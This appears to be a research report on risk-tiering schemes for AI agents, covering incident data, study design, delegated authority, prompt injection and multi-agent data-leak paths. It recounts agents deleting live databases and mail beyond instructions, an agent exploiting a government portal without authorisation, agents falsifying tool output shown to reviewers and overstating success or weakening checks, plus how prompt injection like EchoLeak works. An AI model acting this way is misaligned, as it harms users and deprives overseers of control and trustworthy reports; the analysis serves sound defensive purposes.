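The finding that most harm has no attacker depends on what counts as an incident. In the Agent Incident Registry, 44 of the 81 realized harms among generative agents came from attacks in the wild and 34 (42%) from failures without an adversary. In ROGUE-AI, 86% had no attacker. The difference is probably partly because Wang and colleagues excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and put campaigns described in threat reports in a separate group. Victims of attacks may also be slower to go public than users whose own agent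 deleted their files. Accidents are common in both collections, but we can't tell from either whether they outnumber attacks overall.

A scheme built mainly from demonstrated attacks could easily overlook accidents. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, more than half of the 20 extra risk factors for coding assistants describe attacks, such as instructions hidden in invisible characters. Some of the others, such as access to live systems, would matter in an accident, but none covers an agent that confuses one database with another. *Recursive Governance* requires prompt injection tests for top-tier agents, but these would not have revealed Replit's shared database, because the incident did not involve prompt injection.

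Coding tools provide many more examples of accidents. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical in severity. In one case, an agent asked to set up cloud services for a small dataset chose a database costing $375 a month without warning the developer about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

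These figures have the same gap as the registry. 547 is 3.3% of 16,586, but that is a share of posted issues, and users who have no problems rarely post. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that over 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing and setup. Those tasks may be especially dangerous, or people may simply use coding agents mostly for them.

### Risk levels that annotators assign after the event

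*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find reports of AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news articles and group those reports into 54,386 incidents. The incidents involve AI of every kind, not only agents. Each has one of the AI Act's four risk levels, so comparing harm across the levels might seem simple.

The labels aren't suitable for testing whether risk tiers track harm. A language model first labelled 2,285 incidents from news summaries, and experts then reviewed the labels. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the summaries had already told them how each incident turned out when they chose its risk level.

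Suppose a mail assistant deletes a hospital's correspondence. Sorting mail isn't a listed use under the AI Act, so the assistant would not be high-risk. An annotator who reads about the hospital might well label the incident high-risk anyway. If annotators often do this, severe incidents will cluster in the high-risk level because annotators considered severity when labeling them, and the labels can't be used to test whether the levels predict severity.

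According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU legislator and the Commission define the Act's risk levels in advance, through an abstract risk assessment. To test these levels, annotators would have to work from documents that existed before the incident, such as the provider's statement of purpose, without knowing what happened later.

Most of RiskNet's labels are also unreliable. A smaller language model, trained on the experts' labels, classified the full dataset, but in tests it chose the same risk level as the experts only 54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say that the labels are not legal judgments and recommend them for aggregate analysis, but aggregation doesn't remove errors that depend on the outcome. Even with perfect labels, one could calculate only each level's share of incidents, not its harm rate.

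### Scoring the agents behind six incidents

Another approach is to check which tier a scheme would have given agents that caused harm. The next table does this for six incidents under ARC's rule, which puts an agent in the top tier if it has the worst score on any dimension. Five of the incidents come from Wang, Al Hasan and their colleagues, and the sixth is the gym-booking assistant described earlier. The scores are judgement calls based on short public descriptions.

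| Agent and incident | Likely tier before use | Likely tier after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a live database | Middle, if the assessor thought it used test data | Top: irreversible damage |
| An assistant deleted over 200 emails after losing the instruction only to suggest deletions | Middle, if a person was to approve each deletion | Top: irreversible damage |
| A coding agent removed the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club | Top: reached an outside cloud service | Top |
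| A wallet agent sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency after mixing up units | Top: could execute transactions | Top |
| A coding agent ran up a $2,400 cloud bill | Top: reached an outside cloud service | Top |
| A gym-booking assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list | Top: reached an outside booking system | Top |

With hindsight, all six agents belong in the top tier, but an assessor might have placed only four of them there before use. To place the other two correctly, the assessor would have had to know that the test database was the live one and that the assistant would forget its instruction, and could easily have got these facts wrong.

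Even six out of six would prove little, because a rule that put every agent in the top tier would do equally well. What matters is how the harmful agents compare with the harmless ones:

strength of the evidence = share of harmful agents in the top tier ÷ share of harmless agents in the top tier

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, ten of which will cause harm. Assume the top tier includes all ten, along with 72% of the 990 harmless agents (about 713), the same share as in the earlier example of crowding under ARC. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4. An agent in the top tier has a 1.4% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for an agent chosen at random.

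The invented company in the first section has a ratio of about 10. Its small top tier caught only 9% of the harmful agents, but being in that tier is a much stronger sign that an agent is harmful.

A large top tier that included every agent that causes harm would still have one use, because the company could safely relax its oversight of the other 277 agents. But the company would need a lot of data to know that this was safe. Even if none of the 277 caused harm in a year, their true harm rate could be as high as 1.1% (the upper end of a 95% interval), slightly above the average for all the agents.

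The sample of incidents is also biased in the rule's favour. An agent that causes enough harm to make the news has usually done irreversible damage, moved money or reached an outside system, and any of these can result in the worst score. A fairer sample would include small harms that didn't make the news, but public records contain few of them.

### Usage data that could serve as a denominator

Several organisations have published data on how people use agents. The broadest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

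A tiering study would need facts about each agent, such as whether it takes irreversible actions. These can't be derived from the call data because Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' separate calls into sessions. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one irreversible action. But if all the irreversible calls came from a few mail-sending agents, nearly all agents would have none. With the same 0.8% rate, a scheme that put agents with irreversible actions in the top tier could therefore place very few agents there or most of them.

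An Anthropic model made the classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. It also often failed to distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the data include less about office assistants.

Incident rates are easier to estimate for coding agents because some developers let a tool record whole sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a growing public collection of these logs, with 2 million tool calls from more than 700 code projects as of September 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of that collection with another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Sessions are a sensible unit of exposure because investigators can count both those that went well and those that didn't.

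At least one analysis has calculated rates per session of use. The LessWrong post *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its researchers' own coding agents. The researchers used a language model to look for two kinds of misbehaviour. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely overstated its success, and in 1.9% it severely weakened a check on its work without permission. Unlike the registry's percentages, these rates include harmless sessions in the denominator.

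These sessions still can't test a tiering scheme, since nobody assigned tiers to the agents beforehand. Most coding agents can edit files and run commands, so they might all be in the same tier. "Severe" misbehaviour in this analysis includes blatant dishonesty that had no serious consequences. The researchers warn against comparing models because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A comparison of tiers would have the same problem if people gave their riskiest tasks to top-tier agents.

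A rate of harm can be calculated only when the incidents and the usage come from the same agents. The 326 serious failures on GitHub, for instance, can't be meaningfully divided by the number of sessions in SWE-chat, because the failures come from a different and much larger group of users.

### A study that could test tiers

The missing study would start with an inventory of every agent in one or more organisations, including those nobody expects to cause trouble. Assessors would score each agent before it is deployed and record the date. They should keep the individual answers as well as the tier, so that an investigator can later calculate what ARC, the weighted sum and the AI Act's categories would each have predicted for the same agents. Each answer should also have a source, so that "uses test data" means someone has checked the connection. That check might have made a difference in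 the Replit case.

The organisation would then log how long each agent runs, how many sessions it completes and how many consequential actions it takes. It would start a new entry whenever an agent gets a new model, tool or task. Otherwise, an incident in December might count against a tier assigned in January, before the agent changed.

Recording harm the same way for every tier would probably be the hardest part. To offset the closer monitoring of top-tier agents, the organisation could randomly sample the same proportion of sessions from each tier and give them to reviewers who don't know the tier. The reviewers would record realized harm separately from near misses, and note who suffered the harm and how much it cost. The study would also need to record each agent's controls, so that investigators could account for their effect on harm rates.

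A study comparing harm rates between tiers would have to be fairly large. Suppose a fifth of agents are in the top tier, and harmful events occur at a rate of 3% a year there and 1% a year in the lower tiers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, investigators would need to follow about 1,900 agents for a year, and they could expect about 27 harmful events. If the top tier were only twice as risky as the rest, they would need about 6,100 agents. These harm rates are guesses, and if harm is rarer, the study would need more agents.

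Few companies have that many agents, so several would probably have to pool their records. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases mostly contain high-level information, while developers and the companies that deploy agents can collect detailed data on their own systems. The paper also says that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. A company might be more willing to share if it gave an outside body tiers, running times and harm counts instead of logs.

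A cheaper version could begin with existing records. Epidemiologists call it a case-control study: an investigator takes all the agents in a company that caused harm and a random sample of those that didn't. Assessors then score both groups using only documents from before any incident, without knowing which agents caused harm. The result is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (harmful agents in the top tier ÷ harmful agents below it) ÷ (harmless agents in the top tier ÷ harmless agents below it)

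When harm is rare, this is close to the ratio of the harm rates. With 30 harmful agents and 120 harmless ones, assessors would need to score only 150 agents instead of thousands. They would miss any harm that the company never noticed, and old documents might describe some agents poorly. But unlike the table of six incidents, the study would show how many harmless agents are also in the top tier.

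## How tiers should weigh delegated authority

An agent's tier should probably depend most on the worst irreversible action it can take, including through access nobody meant it to use. This is a better guide than what its owner permits or whether a person approves its actions. The evidence for this comes from incidents and simulations, not measured harm rates.

### Four facts that an autonomy score merges

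Two agents with the same autonomy score can differ greatly in power if only one can access the firm's bank password. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting agents, therefore separates autonomy, which is how far an agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, from authority, which is the permissions the organisation grants it, such as to read, write or make payments.

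A tier needs finer distinctions than that. For the office manager's assistant, an assessor would want to know four things:

- What she permits. She wants the assistant to send meeting invitations and tidy up files.
- What its access allows. Her account can also delete the entire shared drive.
- Whether anyone can undo the action. The firm can restore a deleted file if it has a backup and the backup works.
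- Whether a person checks first. She might approve each deletion, or she might find out about it afterwards.

Permission often exists only as an instruction, which an agent can misread, forget or ignore. An agent can't exceed its access merely by misunderstanding, because access depends on accounts, passwords and networks. In two of the incidents below, the owners had a clear idea of what they wanted the agent to do but underestimated what else it could do. The foreword to the World Economic Forum guide describes nearly the reverse problem, in which organisations grasp what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

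### How ten deletions can outweigh 20,000 edits

A simple model shows why rarely used powers matter so much:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody stops it × loss per wrong action

An agent's total expected loss is the sum of this over every kind of action it takes. Here are invented figures for one year of the office manager's assistant, with nobody checking its work:

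| Action | Number | Chance of being wrong | Chance nobody stops it | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 20,000 | 1% | 100% | $5 | $1,000 |
| Delete a shared folder | 10 | 1% | 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The ten deletions account for 95% of the expected loss. At these frequencies, their expected loss exceeds that of the edits whenever a wrong deletion costs more than $10,000.

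The firm would have trouble learning this from experience. In a typical year it would see about 200 wrong edits and have a 90% chance of seeing no wrong deletions, so anyone who judged the assistant by its first year would worry about the edits.

The firm should also treat the $200,000 as mostly its own loss. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

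Different safeguards change different parts of the model:

| Safeguard for deletions | Expected loss from deletions |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| A person approves each one and catches half of the wrong ones | $10,000 |
| A person approves each one and catches nine in ten | $2,000 |
| A backup fails one time in 20 and otherwise cuts the loss to $1,000 | $1,095 |
| A backup always works and cuts the loss to $1,000 | $100 |
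| The account can't delete shared folders | $0 |

The ranking depends on the numbers used. For example, a reviewer who caught 99% of wrong deletions would rank above the unreliable backup. But the two backup rows differ by a factor of eleven, so an assessor should know whether anyone has tried restoring the data before marking a deletion "reversible".

Multiplying the four quantities is too simple because it treats them as unrelated. If the office manager had to approve every edit and deletion, at 30 seconds each, she would spend about 167 hours a year on it, and the ten deletions would be scattered among 20,000 mostly unimportant edits. Approving only the deletions would take her five minutes a year, and she would presumably read them more carefully.

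Mistakes also come in clusters. An agent that misunderstands a task may delete hundreds of items in a minute. The expected loss could be the same as for isolated mistakes, but a person who can halt the agent quickly might prevent most of it.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club's online courses. The best source is *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a Substack post by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), the engineer who was using the agent.

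Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Anthropic's Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create new ones. He noticed that the list of new systems was strangely long, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`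 because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the database, network, servers and automated backups.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake could do so much damage only because the agent, which Grigorev had permitted to remove some duplicates, had access to the live platform and its backups.

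The case also shows how hard it is to score reversibility in advance. Grigorev believed he had daily backups, so an assessor who asked him would probably have recorded the database as recoverable. When the backups disappeared too, the deletion looked permanent. Then AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account. It restored the database, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

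Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had not fully tested. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automatic process restores one every night to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, although he points out that someone can still switch it off with a command. An agent with enough access could presumably run that command too. His strictest change was to stop the agent from running any Terraform commands.

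### The OpenClaw mail deletion

The same month, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", according to her post quoted in an earlier Fortune (2026) article, but it began deleting her mail. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

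Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says that it "attempted" to delete mail, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), in an AI-written summary, says that it deleted hundreds of messages. Yue's own words describe a deletion in progress, so the agent almost certainly deleted some mail, though the number is less certain.

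The cause is also partly a guess. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that her inbox was too large for the agent to handle. When a session gets too long for the language model to take in at once, the agent compresses the earlier part, and an instruction can get lost. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

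On either explanation, Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the agent's instructions. An assessor might have given the agent a low autonomy score because a person was supposed to confirm each deletion. But the agent could delete mail without confirmation, and it did. If the mail connector had blocked each deletion until Yue clicked a button, the agent could not have deleted mail without her approval, even if it lost her instruction.

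A good record in testing didn't prevent the failure either. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks, so Yue trusted it with small tasks. Even 300 correct deletions in a row would be compatible with an error rate of about 1%, and that assumes the real inbox resembles the test one. Her real inbox was apparently much larger, and if her diagnosis is right, its size caused the failure.

### The Medicare portal

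OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government portal without an account. People have disputed how it got in and whether to call it hacking.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government released in November. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia.

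Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "unacceptable" when he disclosed it in September. Investigators had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

A day later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) offered a more innocent explanation. Archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password, so the agent may have just followed that route. The files it supposedly wrote to the server could have been charts, which the portal created for anyone who requested one. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

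Later evidence makes an innocent visit less likely. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". It had earlier told Services Australia, in an email quoted by Information Age, that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Services Australia's security staff then confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. An open guest entrance could explain how the agent reached the server without a password, but not the instructions it sent. The logs might resolve the remaining doubt.

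The direct harm seems to have been small. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. If the agent had caused a serious leak, though, it could not have undone it, because anyone who had read the files would still know what was in them.

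A list of this agent's credentials would not have revealed the danger, because the agent was nominally a research assistant that read web pages. Its reach also depended on its own skill and on the weaknesses of other people's servers. Martin describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce that found the same group of agents had used real attack techniques on other websites during ordinary data retrieval tasks. Open internet access is therefore itself a form of authority for a capable agent. A company could estimate how much authority that access gives by testing the agent against deliberately vulnerable websites, or it could limit the agent to an approved list of sites.

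### Whether human approval should lower a tier

The two scoring schemes and the EU's draft guidelines treat human approval very differently. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives an agent the lowest autonomy score if a person approves every action, but this lowers the agent's tier only if no other dimension has a high score. Approval counts for much more in *Recursive Governance* because it multiplies autonomy by impact. Moving an agent from 5 (no review) to 1 (approval of every action) on the autonomy scale cuts that product by 80%, as if reviewers caught 80% of harmful actions. Some reviewers might, but the figure comes from how the scale is numbered, not from observing reviewers.

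Under the draft guidelines, a human reviewer doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk tier. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a reviewer doesn't change the system's intended purpose, and that the AI Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk. If oversight lowered the tier, a provider could leave the high-risk tier by adding a reviewer, and would then have no legal duty to keep the reviewer.

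Much of this disagreement is about which kind of risk a tier should measure. In the model, inherent risk is the expected loss if nobody stops a wrong action, and residual risk is the expected loss given the actual chance that nobody does. The hypothetical assistant's deletions have an inherent expected loss of $20,000 a year, which falls to a residual $2,000 if a reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes. The EU's approach is closer to measuring inherent risk, while an autonomy score that falls when actions need approval brings a tier closer to measuring residual risk.

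A firm needs both figures, for different decisions. Inherent risk should determine how strict the controls must be, because a firm can't sensibly relax a control just because it is working. Residual risk should determine whether the agent may run with those controls in place. A scheme that records only the $2,000 doesn't show how much that figure depends on one person paying attention. If the office manager goes on holiday and her replacement approves everything, the expected loss returns to $20,000, but the form still shows $2,000.

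A tier can reasonably treat an assistant that only drafts letters differently from one that also sends them, because the first has less power and ignoring the difference would give firms no credit for choosing the safer design. The EU rules partly reflect this distinction. According to Freshfields, the nature and degree of human involvement can help a provider argue that its system only does a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt it from the high-risk tier. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs can qualify for the exemption. A tool that ranks or scores material for a person to assess goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

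The EU exemption therefore depends on the system doing a smaller job, and a similar distinction would work for agents. If the mail assistant's account can't send mail, the assistant has less authority and its tier should reflect that. If the account can send mail but the assistant is supposed to wait for approval, the approval is a control whose value depends on how well people review.

### How well people catch mistakes

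Grigorev reviewed his agent's work twice on the same evening. He stopped it from creating duplicates because the list was obviously too long, but he let `terraform destroy` run because the agent's reason sounded sensible. He may have been just as careful the second time, but the command looks the same whichever state file Terraform is using, so nothing in the announcement showed that the command would destroy the live platform. A request that included the database's name and row count would have given him a much better chance of preventing the deletion.

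Yue is a specialist in making AI systems do what people want, and her expertise made no difference because the agent never asked her.

Statistics on human involvement don't measure how carefully people review agents' requests. Anthropic estimates that 73% of its customers' tool calls involved a person, but this doesn't show whether that person read the request or would have noticed a bad one. A high approval rate could mean either that reviewers are careless or that agents rarely ask for anything harmful.

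A reviewer may also see misleading information. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research of the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned. A person who relies on such output to approve the next step could make the wrong decision even after reading all of it.

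Even afterwards, it is often hard to tell whether someone gave permission. Hua and colleagues built a system that checks agents' logs for rule violations, such as deleting data without permission. Many agents record a user's consent only as ordinary conversation, which software can't easily verify. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the agents to record permissions and other security details in a fixed format, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. False alarms occurred in about 7% of cases with both versions.

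The design ties each approval to one exact action. If a user approves an email to Alice, the approval doesn't cover a different recipient or an edited message. This would prevent an agent from treating a vague "go ahead" as permission for something else. However, an approval proves only that someone clicked, and they may not have understood what they were approving.

A firm could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones. If the office manager rejected 90 out of 100, her true catch rate would probably be between 82% and 95%, so the remaining loss from deletions would be between about $1,000 and $3,600 a year. The real loss could be higher, because she might be more alert if she knew about the test. Without a measurement like this, a firm should assign the tier as if there were no approval step.

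### Which measure of authority to use

The evidence is fairly strong that permission alone is a bad measure. In all three incidents the agent went beyond its task, and the damage depended on what it could reach. These cases show that an instruction doesn't reliably limit an agent, though they can't show how often this happens. The simulated Replit deletions in ROGUE-AI likewise happened only when the agent could reach the live database.

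The case for ranking agents by their worst irreversible action is more tentative. The two leading causes of real harm in ROGUE-AI were wrong targets and unchecked authority, and limiting access or making actions reversible would plausibly have reduced much of the resulting damage. But without harm rates, nobody can say how much better this ranking would predict harm than a simple autonomy score.

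Ranking agents by whether they can take irreversible actions could also crowd the top tier. Such actions seem to be rare, but probably far more agents can take one than ever do. An agent with almost any office account can send a message that nobody can take back. The ranking would therefore have to account for the size of the loss, so that an agent able to delete a company's customer records ranks above one that could send an embarrassing email.

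This measure at least encourages the right changes. The office manager could lower her assistant's tier by giving it an account that can't delete the shared drive, or by showing that the firm can restore the drive within an hour. Adding "never delete anything important" to its instructions wouldn't change the tier.

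## How tiers should weigh data access and connected actions

An agent's tier should depend on whether it can send private data out, because neither data access nor outward actions do much damage alone. For example, an agent can leak a firm's salaries only if it can both read them and send them to someone. The evidence for scoring access and actions together comes from demonstrated attacks and sandbox tests. Nobody appears to have compared harm rates between agents that can send private data out and agents that can't.

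Adding separate scores for data access and outward channels misjudges the risk of a leak. Suppose an assessor rates each from 0 to 3. An agent with full data access and no channel scores 3, as does an agent with every channel and no data. An agent with a little of both scores only 2, yet it is the only one of the three that can leak data. Multiplying the scores would give 0, 0 and 1, which at least puts the agents in the right order.

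### How untrusted content joins data to a way out

Something still has to make the agent send the data. It could be a simple mistake, but researchers have mostly studied prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The user is usually the victim. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who named the attack, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where users trick a model into producing something its maker forbids.

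The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and can't reliably identify which parts to follow. Filtering out suspicious phrases gives only limited protection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and a plausible request from a supplier looks much like ordinary email.

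The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the startup Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and that Microsoft took five months to fix it. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot would read the email in the background, search the company's internal files and expose what it found, without the user clicking on anything.

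Nobody documented harm to a customer, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" but technical impact as "total" in its assessment in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the path existed in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers use such paths.

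### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls the Copilot weakness an example of it. Willison advises removing one of the three, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks isn't good enough. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 14 emails would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

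Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, meaning a stretch of work in which the model keeps the same context, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

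Either idea could serve as a tiering rule, with the top tier for agents that have all three properties. The office manager's assistant has them all. Meta discusses a similar email agent, and its suggestions translate into three ways to bring hers within the rule:

| Property removed | What changes for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Sensitive data and systems | It works in a test account with no real mail or files |
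| Outward actions | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each message |

The trifecta covers fewer attacks than the Rule of Two. An email that tricks an agent into deleting the shared drive needs no outward channel, so it falls outside the trifecta. The Rule of Two covers it because deletion changes something. But Meta's original diagram marked untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change things as "safe", and Willison objected in *Prompt injection* (2025) that this pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security. Under that definition, an agent without access to sensitive systems can change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

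Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule now depends on what an assessor considers sensitive, and his definition of "sensitive" refers to the agent's own user. The gym-booking assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list. An assessor thinking about the user's security would be unlikely to call a gym's booking system sensitive, and so would overlook the person who lost their place.

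The rule's fallback, human supervision, also looks weak. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of those commands. Meta itself warns that users may confirm requests blindly. This weakness is another reason not to put an agent in a lower tier just because a person approves its actions.

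Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, which they may be starting to do. In November 2025, Willison described a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who could adapt got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In the evaluation Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its newer models in Claude Code. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 5%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that the system could recognise a harmful software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to install.

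Even if the new models are as resistant as they seem, their resistance is a control, so it belongs in the assessment of residual risk. It can change with the next model, while the path from private data to an outward action remains until someone removes a connection.

A bigger problem for tiering is that many agents have all three properties. Almost any useful office assistant reads mail from strangers, sees confidential files and can send information out, so a top tier based on the trifecta would soon become as crowded as ARC's.

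Outward channels are also easy to overlook. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data even though the messages it sent without approval went only to the user's own inbox. Those messages could contain images that loaded from an outside server when the user opened them, and the image requests could carry data to that server. An assessor who read "writes only to its own user" would reasonably have recorded no outward channel. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, limits outgoing requests directly, so it should give an assessor a firmer basis for recording no outward channel than a description of what the agent is meant to do.

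### When two agents complete the path

The properties can also be split across several agents. Suppose the office manager's firm has a records agent, which reads staff files, contracts and accounts and writes summaries to an internal folder. It also has a messaging agent, which reads and answers customers' messages but can't see the firm's records. Each agent on its own satisfies the Rule of Two.

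Then someone lets the messaging agent query the records agent so that it can tell customers when their contracts expire. A customer can now write a message that makes the messaging agent ask for a competitor's prices and include them in its reply. The firm permits each step, so checking permissions call by call doesn't solve this. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in a system that checks permissions that way.

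*Recursive Governance* gives each agent a weighted score. If both agents have an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4, the records agent scores 16.0 with 4 tool points, and the messaging agent scores 16.8 with 6. Both scores are just inside the middle tier, which runs from 15.2 to 28.5. The new connection counts as one more read-only internal tool, so it raises the messaging agent's score by 0.2, to 17.0.

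| Rule for the linked pair | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | 33.0, top tier | Puts any two middle-tier agents in the top tier |
| Take the worse score | 17.0, middle tier | Misses the path |
| Score the pair as one agent with the maximum impact of 10 | 28.2, middle tier | Still misses the path |
| Look for a path from private data to an outward action | Top tier | Requires a map of the connections |

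Adding the scores puts the pair in the correct tier, but only because any two middle-tier agents have a combined score of at least 30.4, which is enough for the top tier. Two middle-tier agents that only read dashboards would also reach it.

ARC, which takes the worst score on any dimension, puts this pair in the top tier. But it would put the messaging agent there on its own, because that agent can send data outside the firm. If the messaging agent could write only to staff, both agents could score at most 2 on every dimension. The pair's worst score would then also be 2, even though together they could send the directors' salaries to every employee.

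An assessor would look for paths by listing where private data is stored, where untrusted content enters and which actions have outside effects, then drawing an arrow wherever one agent's output can become another's input. The whole path gets a high tier if it leads from private data to an action with outside effects and untrusted content can influence an agent along the way. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) automates something similar by tracing data through an application's source code to the tools that can send it out. It ranks these tools as high, medium or low priority based on how severe the operation is, how much users can control its input and how sensitive the data is.

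### How much linking changes the risk

The clearest measurements come from tests of "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load as needed. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built 150 sandbox cases. Each pairs a skill that finds something, such as a file or a device, with a skill that acts, for example by changing access permissions. They counted an outcome as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target the first had found.

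Agents caused the harmful outcome in none of the runs with only the first skill, 1.4% with only the second, and 33.6% with both. The request in the runs with both skills used ordinary work language and didn't tell the agent to combine them harmfully. The 33.6% is an average across nine models, which ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so the danger of the same connection can depend heavily on the model.

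Skills can pass along endorsements as well as data. In another test, a security-review skill endorsed something the agent could then install, which raised the average rate of harmful installations across five models from 1.1% to 83.9%. An assessor who maps only the flow of confidential files would miss this connection.

Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path as a product:

path risk = chance that the agent takes the path × chance of harm once it does

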